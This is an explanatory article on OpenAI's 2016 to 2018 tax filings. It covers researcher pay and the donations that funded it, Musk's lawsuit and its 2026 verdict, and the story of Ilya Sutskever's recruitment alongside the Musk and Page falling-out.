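# OpenAI's 2016 Researcher Salaries and the Donations That Paid for Them

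## What did OpenAI's tax filings show it paid its researchers?

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a charity. In its launch statement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that would work to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher from Google, became research director. Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. The other seven founding members were engineers and scientists, including Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Diederik (Durk) Kingma, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. The co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator (YC), and Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla.

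According to the same statement, backers including Musk, Altman and Amazon's cloud computing arm had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, its first full year, a little over 1 percent of that commitment.

In 2016 OpenAI applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, to be recognised as a tax-exempt charity. It told the IRS that it did not plan to develop commercial products and would make its research freely available, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report on the application. All but the smaller exempt organisations must file a full return, called Form 990, every year. They must let the public inspect each return for three years, under the rules in the IRS's *Public disclosure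 and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*. A charity like OpenAI may keep its donors' names private, but not the pay of its leading staff.

The IRS's *Form 990 Part VII* lists the people an organisation must name: all current directors and officers, paid or not; up to 20 "key employees", meaning people with certain responsibilities who earn more than $150,000; and the five best-paid of the remaining employees, if they earn at least $100,000. The main figure beside each name is reportable compensation, which is the amount on the person's annual wage statement, the Form W-2, according to the accounting firm Kahn Litwin. The figure therefore covers taxable pay for one calendar year, including bonuses, while most benefits go in a separate column. Technology companies don't have to publish their scientists' pay in this way, so OpenAI's returns are an unusual record of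 what AI researchers earned in the mid-2010s.

### The 2016 filing

Sutskever was by a wide margin the best-paid person at OpenAI in 2016. He received $1,912,282, made up of $900,000 in base salary, a $1,000,000 bonus and $12,282 in untaxed benefits, according to the full return on Siviq, a website that republishes non-profit filings field by field. The usually quoted figure of $1.9 million excludes the benefits.

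Two other recruits received bonuses. Ian Goodfellow, another Google researcher, had invented a technique that computers use to generate realistic images. Pieter Abbeel was a robotics professor on leave from the University of California, Berkeley. Neither worked at OpenAI for the whole year. Goodfellow arrived in March and Abbeel in June, according to a New York Times article that The Independent reprinted.

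| Name and title in the filing | Base pay | Bonus | Benefits | Total, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, research director | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $12,282 | $1,912,282 |
| Ian Goodfellow, research scientist | $208,243 | $600,000 | $11,619 | $819,862 |
| Pieter Abbeel, technical staff | $175,000 | $250,000 | $4,360 | $429,360 |
| Vicki Cheung, research engineer | $297,917 | none | $5,851 | $303,768 |
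| John Schulman, senior researcher | $275,000 | none | $5,596 | $280,596 |
| Diederik Kingma, technical staff | $172,917 | none | $9,516 | $182,433 |
| Greg Brockman, chief technology officer | $175,000 | none | $5,801 | $180,801 |

On Siviq's page for the return, the raw fields at the bottom are more reliable than the summary table. The table's "Other" column is out of line with the names, so it wrongly shows Kingma receiving an extra $1,005,801. The raw fields list the three bonuses without names, but each fits one person to the dollar when added to base pay, and the sums match the pay figures in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of non-profit tax returns.

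OpenAI did not pay Musk or Altman, and reported that they worked an average of three and five hours a week, respectively, as directors. It also did not pay Jonathan Levy, its secretary and treasurer. Chris Clark, a director who worked half-time as chief operating officer, received $40,942 from OpenAI and $164,871 from a related organisation.

The return also shows that sixteen people earned more than $100,000 from OpenAI in 2016, seven of whom are in the table. The other nine are unnamed because the rules require names only for the five best-paid employees outside the leadership. Kingma was the lowest paid of those five, at $172,917, so if OpenAI filled in the form correctly, none of the nine earned more than he did. Zaremba and Karpathy, both founding members, are not on the 2016 list. The million-dollar package was an exception within OpenAI, as was any bonus.

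### The share of the budget

OpenAI spent $7,056,443 on wages, benefits and payroll taxes in 2016, or 63 percent of its total expenses of $11,237,676. It spent another $2,329,935, or about 21 percent, on cloud computing (renting processors in other companies' data centres). That is a modest amount for a laboratory whose experiments depend on computing power, and only about $400,000 more than the research director's package.

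Sutskever, Goodfellow and Abbeel together received $3,161,504, about 45 percent of all staff costs. Their bonuses alone came to $1,850,000, almost exactly as much as the $1,851,298 OpenAI spent on everything other than staff and cloud computing, including rent, conferences, lawyers, outside services, travel and office supplies.

OpenAI reported 52 employees on its Form 990, where an employer enters the number of people for whom it filed wage statements for the calendar year. Someone who worked at the laboratory only for the summer, or who started in December, counts as one employee. Dividing staff costs by 52 gives about $136,000 per employee, but this average therefore means very little as a measure of pay.

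The wage figures support the same conclusion. Besides the eight paid people it named, OpenAI had 44 employees, who earned about $2.5 million in total. Nine of them earned more than $100,000 each, so the remaining 35 earned at most about $1.6 million, an average of less than $50,000. Full-time researchers and engineers in San Francisco would not have worked for that. Most of the 35 were probably there for only part of the year, as one would expect at an organisation that had only just begun hiring.

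### Why $1.9 million was not a salary

The total on Form 990 is what a person received between January and December, which makes it a poor guide to their later earnings. In OpenAI's first year, a signing bonus raised a person's total, while starting partway through the year reduced the salary included in it.

Goodfellow received a bonus and worked only part of the year. His base pay of $208,243 covered roughly ten months, which implies a salary of about $250,000 a year. Scaling his full $808,243 in taxable pay up to twelve months would give about $970,000, nearly four times that salary. Abbeel's $175,000 implies $300,000 a year if he started at the beginning of June. By these estimates, Goodfellow and Abbeel had continuing salaries close to those of Cheung and Schulman, who received no bonus, and the bonuses account for most of the difference in their pay in the table. Sutskever's $900,000,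 which excludes his bonus, was still about three times the next highest rate.

The return labels these payments only as "bonus". The New York Times called them signing bonuses, which is very likely right. OpenAI had recently recruited all three men from established employers, and the amounts are round. OpenAI also answered "no" when the form asked about non-fixed payments, which are sums an employer decides on at its discretion. That answer fits an amount agreed in advance better than a year-end reward for good work.

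### The New York Times article of April 2018

The return attracted little attention until Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, wrote about it in April 2018, well over a year after the period it covered. Metz used the filing to report the pay of Sutskever, Goodfellow and Abbeel, the totals of about $11 million in spending and about $7 million in staff costs, and the number of employees, 52. The article said the three men's pay included signing bonuses but did not say how much of it was bonus and how much was base pay.

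Metz got the rest from his own reporting, including the two starting dates. Sutskever told him that he had turned down offers worth several times what he accepted from OpenAI, including one from Google. Metz also warned that the figures might understate what such researchers could earn elsewhere, because a non-profit cannot grant stock options. People who had worked at the large technology companies, or had considered their offers, told the Times that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Schulman's and Kingma's pay for 2016 fell below that range. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that the most sought-after researchers now earn more than $30 million a year.

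MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*, a short item based on the Times article, repeated the $1.9 million and $800,000 figures without mentioning that either included a bonus. Its headline called the payments salaries, but according to the filing, nobody at OpenAI had a salary of $1 million in 2016.

### The filings for 2017 and 2018

The 2017 return is a partial test of how far the 2016 figures reflected one-off payments. OpenAI's staff costs more than doubled that year to about $15.8 million, and its total expenses rose to $28.7 million. The table below uses ProPublica's data to show the same seven people's taxable pay, excluding benefits.

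| Name | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $748,908 | $175,000 |
| Goodfellow | $808,243 | not listed | not listed |
| Abbeel | $425,000 | $658,077 | not listed |
| Cheung | $297,917 | not listed | not listed |
| Schulman | $275,000 | $718,728 | $541,667 |
| Kingma | $172,917 | $545,833 | $385,128 |
| Brockman | $175,000 | $264,201 | $175,000 |

Sutskever's pay fell by about 60 percent in 2017, to $748,908. ProPublica lists only one pay figure per person for that year and doesn't separate salary from bonus, but his total is too small to include a second payment of a million dollars. It is also less than his 2016 base salary, so his regular pay must have fallen too, beyond the loss of a signing bonus.

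The others listed in both years all earned more in 2017 than in 2016. Schulman's pay rose more than two and a half times and Kingma's more than three times. Abbeel's rose by about half, even though his 2016 pay had included a $250,000 bonus, but part of that increase may reflect more months at work. The totals don't show whether these increases came from higher salaries, new bonuses or both. Goodfellow had gone back to Google after eleven months, and Cheung no longer appears among the people OpenAI had to name. Zaremba, at $508,584, and Karpathy, at $424,231, appeared on the list for the first time.

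Pay at the top was much more even in 2017 than in 2016. Sutskever earned eleven times as much as Kingma in 2016, but less than one and a half times as much in 2017. OpenAI paid at least five researchers more than half a million dollars each that year.

In 2018 Sutskever's taxable pay fell again, to $175,000, the same as Brockman's, and Schulman became the best-paid person on the list. From 2016 to 2018 Sutskever received about $2.8 million, two-thirds of it in 2016. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces the 2018 return, lists staff costs of $15.4 million for 113 employees and total expenses of $51.5 million. Staff costs were therefore 30 percent of spending in 2018, down from 63 percent in 2016 and about 55 percent in 2017.

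## Whose money paid the salaries?

OpenAI's income in 2016 was $13,807,074, according to the return on Siviq. All but $22,437 of that came from gifts, and the rest was rent and a few dollars of investment income. Donors therefore paid the salaries. The public copy of the return omits their names, but it includes enough detail to work out how most of the money arrived.

### The $10 million in cash and Altman's loan

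One of the gifts, worth $3,784,637, was not cash. Charities must state how they valued noncash gifts, and OpenAI wrote "loan balance". Elsewhere in the return, OpenAI reported that Sam Altman had lent it $3,750,000 for "operations", with a written agreement and the board's approval. It also recorded $34,637 in interest expense for the year. The loan and the interest add up to exactly the value of the gift.

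Altman apparently forgave the loan, interest included, and OpenAI counted it as a gift. Its balance sheet for the end of 2016 supports this, since the only liabilities are $92,657 in unpaid bills and similar items. Without the loan, the year's gifts come to exactly $10,000,000, all in cash.

That was not enough to pay for the year. OpenAI's expenses alone were $11.2 million, and it also had to buy equipment, which accounting rules spread over several years. The return allows a reconstruction of the cash that came in and went out:

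| Cash in 2016 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash gifts | $10,000,000 |
| Altman's loan | $3,750,000 |
| Rent and investment income | $22,437 |
| Running costs paid in cash | −$11,017,988 |
| Equipment and building work | −$658,291 |
| Prepayments and other assets | −$182,538 |
| Cash left at year-end | $1,913,620 |

These running costs leave out depreciation, unpaid bills and the interest on Altman's loan. The result matches the cash on OpenAI's balance sheet to the dollar, so OpenAI received the loan in cash and paid no interest on it. Without the loan, OpenAI would have ended the year about $1.84 million short.

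The $10 million would have covered the $7.1 million in staff costs, but OpenAI paid its staff and its other bills from the same pool of cash. Nothing in the return links Sutskever's $1.9 million, or anyone else's pay, to a particular donor.

### Where the $10 million came from

Schedule B, the part of the return that lists large donors, has the word "RESTRICTED" in place of every name, address and amount. A more useful schedule measures how much of a charity's support comes from the public, which helps determine whether the charity avoids the stricter rules for private foundations. In this calculation, a donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. The limit does not apply to money from governments or from other publicly supported charities.

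OpenAI's total support was $13,784,681, so the limit was $275,694 per donor. OpenAI excluded $3,508,943 as being over the limit, which is exactly Altman's forgiven loan minus the limit. It therefore applied the limit only to Altman's gift and counted the whole $10 million as public support.

That could be correct in two ways. At least 37 donors could have given no more than $275,694 each, but their gifts would be unlikely to total exactly $10 million. More likely, the money came through other public charities. This inference rests on a single line of the return, which OpenAI may have filled in incorrectly. If the line is right, none of the large cash gifts came directly from Elon Musk or his private foundation, because the limit would have applied to both.

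Evidence from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI fits this explanation. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling in the case, which describes how Musk made his donations. He first gave to YC.org, Y Combinator's charitable arm, which acted as OpenAI's "fiscal sponsor". A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project that does not yet have its own tax exemption. Once OpenAI had its exemption, Musk used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership of the money, but may recommend which charities should receive it. Neither side could point to a case in which YC.org or the funds had failed to pass Musk's money on.

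### How much Musk gave in 2016

According to the ruling, Musk donated about $38 million, including "$5 million per quarter from 2016 to 2017" and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent. He cannot have made the quarterly gifts in all eight quarters, since those alone would have totaled $40 million. Subtracting the rent from the total leaves about $25 million, or five gifts of $5 million.

Four of those gifts cannot have reached OpenAI in 2016 either, because they would have totaled $20 million, twice the cash it received. At most two arrived that year, and if Musk made a third, it was still with YC.org or another intermediary when the year ended.

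Two gifts of $5 million would account for the $10 million exactly, so Musk most likely supplied all or nearly all of OpenAI's cash gifts in 2016, and Altman's loan provided almost all the other cash that came in. Musk's share of the total would then be a little under three-quarters. This isn't proven, because other backers could also have given through YC.org.

According to the ruling, Musk began paying the office rent in September 2016, but two gifts of $5 million would leave none of that year's cash gifts to cover it. Musk's side may have paid the landlord directly, or OpenAI may have received the rent money later.

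### The competing totals

Estimates of Musk's total giving range from $15 million to $100 million, but he promised more. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Altman asked him by text message in 2015 for $30 million over five years. In a statement responding to Musk's first lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published an email in which he urged the founders to announce a much larger commitment, $1 billion, instead of the $100 million they had planned to raise. He wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) reports that Musk agreed at the 2026 trial that he had said he would commit up to that amount.

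Musk's estimates of how much he had given fell over time. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023). Later that year he told the television channel CNBC that the figure was "on the order of $50 million", according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. The same article reported that the news site TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million. In April 2026 Musk testified, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge had to tell him to answer the question.

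| Amount | When and where | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 billion | Musk's 2015 email, in OpenAI's statement | A promise to make up whatever others did not give |
| About $100 million | Musk, March 2023, in Fortune | His claimed donations, with no breakdown |
| About $50 million | Musk, 2023, in The Tribune | His rough estimate in an interview |
| About $15 million | TechCrunch, 2023, in The Tribune | Only the donations that reporters could trace |
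| Less than $45 million | March 2024 statement by OpenAI | An upper limit on Musk's donations |
| About $38 million | January 2026 ruling, in FindLaw; Musk's testimony, in Bloomberg | Money sent through intermediaries, including $12.7 million for rent |

The $38 million is the best supported of these figures. Musk stated it under oath, although a larger number would have served his interests, and the court treated it as undisputed. It already includes the rent, so adding the rent would count it twice. OpenAI's "less than $45 million" is compatible with it. TechCrunch's $15 million is also compatible if it came from public filings, which list a grant from a donor-advised fund as a gift from Vanguard or Fidelity and need not name the donor who recommended it.

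Jared Birchall, Musk's financial adviser, took jurors through a summary of about 60 donations that he said Musk had directed, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The rent ran for four years, so monthly rent payments would explain most of the difference between that total and five quarterly gifts.

Musk also gave four Tesla cars. Bloomberg reported that he offered free Teslas to Sutskever and others at OpenAI in a 2017 email thread, and that he told the jury he had paid full price for them. Musk and OpenAI had agreed before his testimony that the cars were a donation to OpenAI, and Chris Clark, its chief operating officer in 2016, had sent Musk confirmation of their value. Musk argued in court that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, including the name OpenAI. These may have helped with recruiting.

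### The other donors

OpenAI received about $133.2 million in gifts between 2016 and 2020, according to its motion asking the court to decide the case without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). Musk gave $38 million, about 29 percent of the total. The remaining $95 million is consistent with OpenAI's earlier statement that other donors had given more than $90 million.

Few of the other donors' payments are public. Altman's forgiven loan is the clearest case from 2016. Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing power that year in return for being named as a sponsor, which lowered OpenAI's costs but provided no cash. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided money in 2017. The 2015 launch statement also listed Greg Brockman, the investors Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC's research arm among the donors, but it recorded promises rather than payments.

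### How Musk's quarterly gifts ended

By 2017 the founders had decided that their research would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise in donations. They discussed creating a for-profit company. OpenAI said in 2024 that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and that he withheld his funding midway through the negotiations. Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly as new investors joined. He said the other founders went back on what they had agreed because they wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves.

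On September 20, 2017, Musk emailed them that the discussions were over and that they could either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He wrote that he would give no more money until they had made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk.

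Musk did not resume the quarterly $5 million gifts. He testified before the trial that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and that he stopped the gifts after that. He left the board in February 2018 but continued to pay for the office. His last payment was on September 14, 2020.

Losing the quarterly gifts directly threatened the payroll. OpenAI's staff costs averaged about $4 million a quarter in 2017, so one gift from Musk would have covered them for a quarter with about $1 million left over. According to OpenAI, Hoffman "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations". Musk's money can therefore explain much of what OpenAI paid its researchers in 2016 and the first half of 2017, but much less of what it paid afterwards.

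### Did the gifts come with conditions?

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, after dropping an earlier case in a California state court. He argued that they had used his charitable gifts to build a business. His complaint eventually contained 26 claims, but only two were left when the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). He still claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that the defendants had been unjustly enriched, meaning they had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. Musk asked the court to award up to $134 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm and to remove Altman and Brockman.

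The trust claim depended on the conditions Musk had attached to his donations. Under the legal rules Gonzalez Rogers applied, a gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI make its technology open source and remain a non-profit. Neither condition would have limited what OpenAI paid its researchers.

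OpenAI first argued that Musk had not given it any cash, because he had given the money to YC.org and the donor-advised funds, which then owned it and made their own donations. This was legally true, and Musk's agreements with them stated that he no longer controlled the money. But the judge refused to throw out the case on this ground. Musk had recommended the grants and the intermediaries had made them, and she saw no reason why a donor should lose the right to sue by using an intermediary. She also found enough evidence on both sides about the conditions to require a trial.

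Musk's best evidence on this point came from 2015. When Altman asked him for money, Musk answered, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and said he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman described his plan for a "pure play" non-profit. These messages show that the structure mattered to Musk, but they fall short of stating a restriction on a gift.

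The testimony was weaker. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk acknowledged no contract set the terms of his donations. He said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and its charter: "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit." OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on the gifts, and none did, according to a trial report quoted by Reece (2026). The witnesses included Birchall and Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, who were among the people most likely to know of any restrictions.

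### The verdict and what it left open

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Timeliness was the first question on their verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so they never reached the conditions. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and immediately dismissed the claims, along with a related claim against Microsoft.

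The trust claim had a three-year time limit. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his quarterly gifts had stopped in 2017 and it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. It also argued that it had spent his donations years before the three-year period began. The 2016 accounts support this for the earliest gifts, since OpenAI had less than $2 million in cash at the end of that year.

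The jury decided when Musk should have sued. It did not decide whether his gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, went too far in the other direction when he called it a substantive decision and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts".

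Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested he would have difficulty, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. As of early December 2026, there was no news of whether Musk had filed an appeal or of a ruling on one. A Chinese report from late November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), mentions his defeat in Oakland but no appeal. It covers a separate case, unrelated to his donations, in which two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. That case is due for trial in Texas in March 2027.

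## How was Sutskever recruited, and why did Musk and Larry Page fall out?

In 2015 Sutskever was a researcher at Google Brain, Google's group for deep learning, the branch of AI in which programs called neural networks learn from large numbers of examples. He was known for work he had done three years earlier as a graduate student at the University of Toronto. He, a fellow student and their professor, Geoffrey Hinton, were the three people behind AlexNet, an image-recognition system (Hetzner and Ivanova, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, 2025). AlexNet recognised flowers, dogs and cars with an accuracy that surprised other scientists.

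Companies soon competed to hire all three. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the rivalries in AI, reports that the Chinese internet company Baidu offered them $12 million. Hinton turned it down and organised an auction between Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, a young London laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. The three stopped the auction at $44 million, while the bids were still climbing, because they wanted to work for Google. So Sutskever had already been through a bidding war and settled for less than the highest price he could get before OpenAI recruited him.

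OpenAI wanted Sutskever because its founders thought progress depended mainly on a few exceptional people. Sutskever agreed, writing to Musk in February 2016 that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that large computing clusters were worth having but mattered less. In line with this view, OpenAI spent three times as much on staff as on cloud computing that year. Musk later testified that Sutskever was one of the top three AI scientists in the world, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

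### From the first proposal to a "solid yes"

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails in chronological order. On May 25, 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", so that someone other than Google would develop the technology first. He thought he could attract many of the 50 or so best researchers. A month later he proposed starting with seven to ten people, and told Musk that even his public support would help with recruiting. Musk replied, "Agree on all." That summer the two men had dinner with several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley.

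By November Sutskever was helping to plan the laboratory. Altman wanted him on the board with Musk and himself, and Brockman mentioned that he, Altman and Sutskever were trying to think of a name for it. But Sutskever had not firmly agreed to leave Google. Brockman told the jury in 2026 that Sutskever would commit to leaving and then "waver", according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. Musk remembered it the same way.

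Sutskever was still undecided on December 11, the day OpenAI launched. At 11:30 that morning, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, planned to make "massive counteroffers" the next day to everyone joining OpenAI. He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people at NIPS", a major machine learning conference, and asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay.

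Musk replied by asking about Sutskever, who was to be research director: "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" He offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain and said he had told his assistant that this was his top priority at any hour. The announcement was due at 1:30. At 12:15 Altman wrote back, "yes committed committed. just gave his word."

### What Google offered

Sutskever testified on May 11, 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) called the offer a salary, but WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* called it annual compensation, which could include stock. WIRED's term is probably safer, since Google paid its leading researchers largely in stock. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that followed the trial, reported that the job was at DeepMind.

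Sutskever was recalling an offer more than ten years old, but earlier evidence supports him. In February 2016, while OpenAI was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow, Brockman worried about what would happen if Google started offering "the numbers they threw at Ilya". Sutskever's 2018 remark that he had refused offers several times larger and that "others did the same", reported by The Independent, also supports his account. Neither source gives a figure, but both show that Google's offer was very large, and both date from long before the lawsuit.

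Google's $6 million offer was just over three times the $1.9 million that OpenAI paid Sutskever in 2016. More than half of OpenAI's payment was a one-off bonus, and his base pay of $900,000 was less than a sixth of Google's offer. If Google had paid $6 million every year from 2016 to 2018, he would have earned $18 million, compared with about $2.8 million in taxable pay at OpenAI. The gap could have been smaller or larger, depending on how much of the offer was stock and how long it would have lasted.

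Money therefore cannot explain why Sutskever chose OpenAI over Google. He also could not have expected shares in OpenAI, because it was a charity and had none to give. In 2018 he told the Times about OpenAI's "mission of ensuring powerful AI benefits all of humanity", and the job also put him in charge of research at a new laboratory. It's hard to know how much each of these influenced his decision.

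OpenAI offered Sutskever money as well as a mission. It paid him far more than anyone else, which suggests that someone thought he would not join or stay for the standard offer. In late November that offer was $175,000 a year plus a stake in YC's startups. The emails don't show when his package was settled, so he may have agreed to join before or after he knew what OpenAI would pay. Either way, the package reduced his financial sacrifice but still left a large one.

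Several popular accounts make the package sound bigger than it was. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, a Fortune article about Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, says that Musk and Altman attracted Sutskever with "a $1.9 million salary and a hefty starting bonus". An excerpt from Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*, published by Big Think, gives the figure as "$1.9 million a year plus stock". Both are wrong according to the tax returns, which show that the $1.9 million included the bonus and was never a yearly rate. The "hefty" extra bonus is Thier's paraphrase, not a quotation from Isaacson, so the mistake should not be blamed on the biography. Isaacson's adaptation of the book for Time magazine does not mention the hire.

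### Isaacson's account of the quarrel

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had been friends with Musk for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at his house in Palo Alto. Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), adapted for Time, gives the best-known account of how they fell out. It begins in 2012, when Musk met Hassabis at a conference and Hassabis warned him that intelligent machines might one day dispose of humanity. Musk invested $5 million in Hassabis's company, DeepMind, to monitor its work, and began raising the subject with Page late at night.

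According to Isaacson, the argument peaked at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards, AI could make humans irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of being a "specist", someone biased in favour of their own species. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

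At the end of that year, Musk heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. He and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise the money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis over Skype. Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI. Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

OpenAI hired Sutskever almost two years later. Thier quotes Musk as telling Isaacson, "Larry felt betrayed and was really mad at me for personally recruiting Ilya." Musk said Page then refused to spend time with him. He also said he had told Page that nobody would have needed a "countervailing force" if Page had been less cavalier about safety. According to Isaacson's book, as reported in Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, the two men barely spoke after OpenAI's launch.

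### Musk's later versions

Musk told the story again in November 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said that his friendship with Page ended over OpenAI and that "the key moment was recruiting Ilya Sutskever". He described the contest as "mostly Demis [Hassabis] on one side and me on the other." Sutskever twice planned to stay at Google and then decided to leave. Musk called it one of the toughest recruiting battles he had fought, and the hire the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success.

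In April 2026 Musk gave the jury a similar account, but named different rivals for Sutskever. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he said Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, had repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. After the hire, he said, Page "refused to speak to me ever again". The two accounts are compatible, since Hassabis worked for a company that Page and Brin had founded. The December 2015 emails support the DeepMind part.

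This was the first time Musk had told the story under oath, according to *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, a TechCrunch article from that week. The article also noted that Page had not commented and that everything Musk said served his lawsuit. The oath adds some weight, but the testimony is still only Musk's account of how Page felt about losing Sutskever.

### When did the quarrel happen?

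Metz and colleagues spoke to two of the guests at the party, and their article dates the argument to July 2015, two years later than Isaacson does. According to the article, Musk and Page sat by a fire pit after dinner during a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday, and some of the more than 30 guests gathered round to listen. Page called Musk a "specieist", and Musk later said that this was "the last straw".

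| Account | When they quarrelled | When the friendship ended |
|---|---|---|
| Isaacson, with Musk's quotation in Thier | Birthday party, 2013 | After Sutskever's hiring in 2015 |
| Metz and colleagues | Birthday party, July 2015 | Soon after the party |
| Musk's testimony, in Roytburg and Reuters | 2015 | After Sutskever's hiring |

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk said in court that the conversation took place in 2015. The later date has better support. Musk and Page often argued about AI, so they may have had similar rows at two parties, but both accounts give the same setting and insult.

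Another problem with Isaacson's order of events is the date of the meeting of DeepMind's safety council. He writes that the council met only once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and that Musk, unimpressed, then began holding his own dinners on AI safety and went to see President Obama in May 2015. Metz and colleagues date the council's first meeting to August 14, 2015, citing three people familiar with it. If they are right, the meeting came too late to have led to the conversation with Obama.

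If the argument at the party took place in July 2015, it could not have prompted Musk's attempt to stop the DeepMind sale in 2013 or given rise to OpenAI. Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" but Altman had proposed the laboratory in May 2015 and Musk had agreed to the plan in June. Musk's long-running worry about Page and Google may well have been one of his reasons for agreeing.

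The later date also complicates the claim that Sutskever's hiring ended the friendship. According to the Times, the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, months before Sutskever agreed to join. They did meet again at the SpaceX council in August, so they had not cut off all contact. Most likely the friendship was already failing by the autumn and Sutskever's hiring ended it. Musk is the only source for Page's anger about the hire, though it would be understandable for Page to be angry that a friend had taken one of Google's best scientists.

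### Who persuaded Sutskever?

Musk claims to have recruited Sutskever "personally," but Brockman testified that he himself was in the middle of the effort and had several conversations with Sutskever as the launch approached. Brockman said he pressed for a commitment and got the final yes in a last-minute text message, Local News Matters reported.

Both men had reasons to favour their own versions. Musk was arguing that OpenAI owed its existence to him, and Brockman was a defendant. OpenAI's lawyer also challenged Musk's reliability during cross-examination, pointing to differences between his trial testimony and his earlier statements.

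The emails from launch day tend to support Brockman's account of the last step. Musk had to ask Altman whether Sutskever had agreed, so Sutskever evidently didn't tell Musk first. Altman didn't say who received Sutskever's answer, but his phrase "just gave his word" fits a last-minute text to Brockman.

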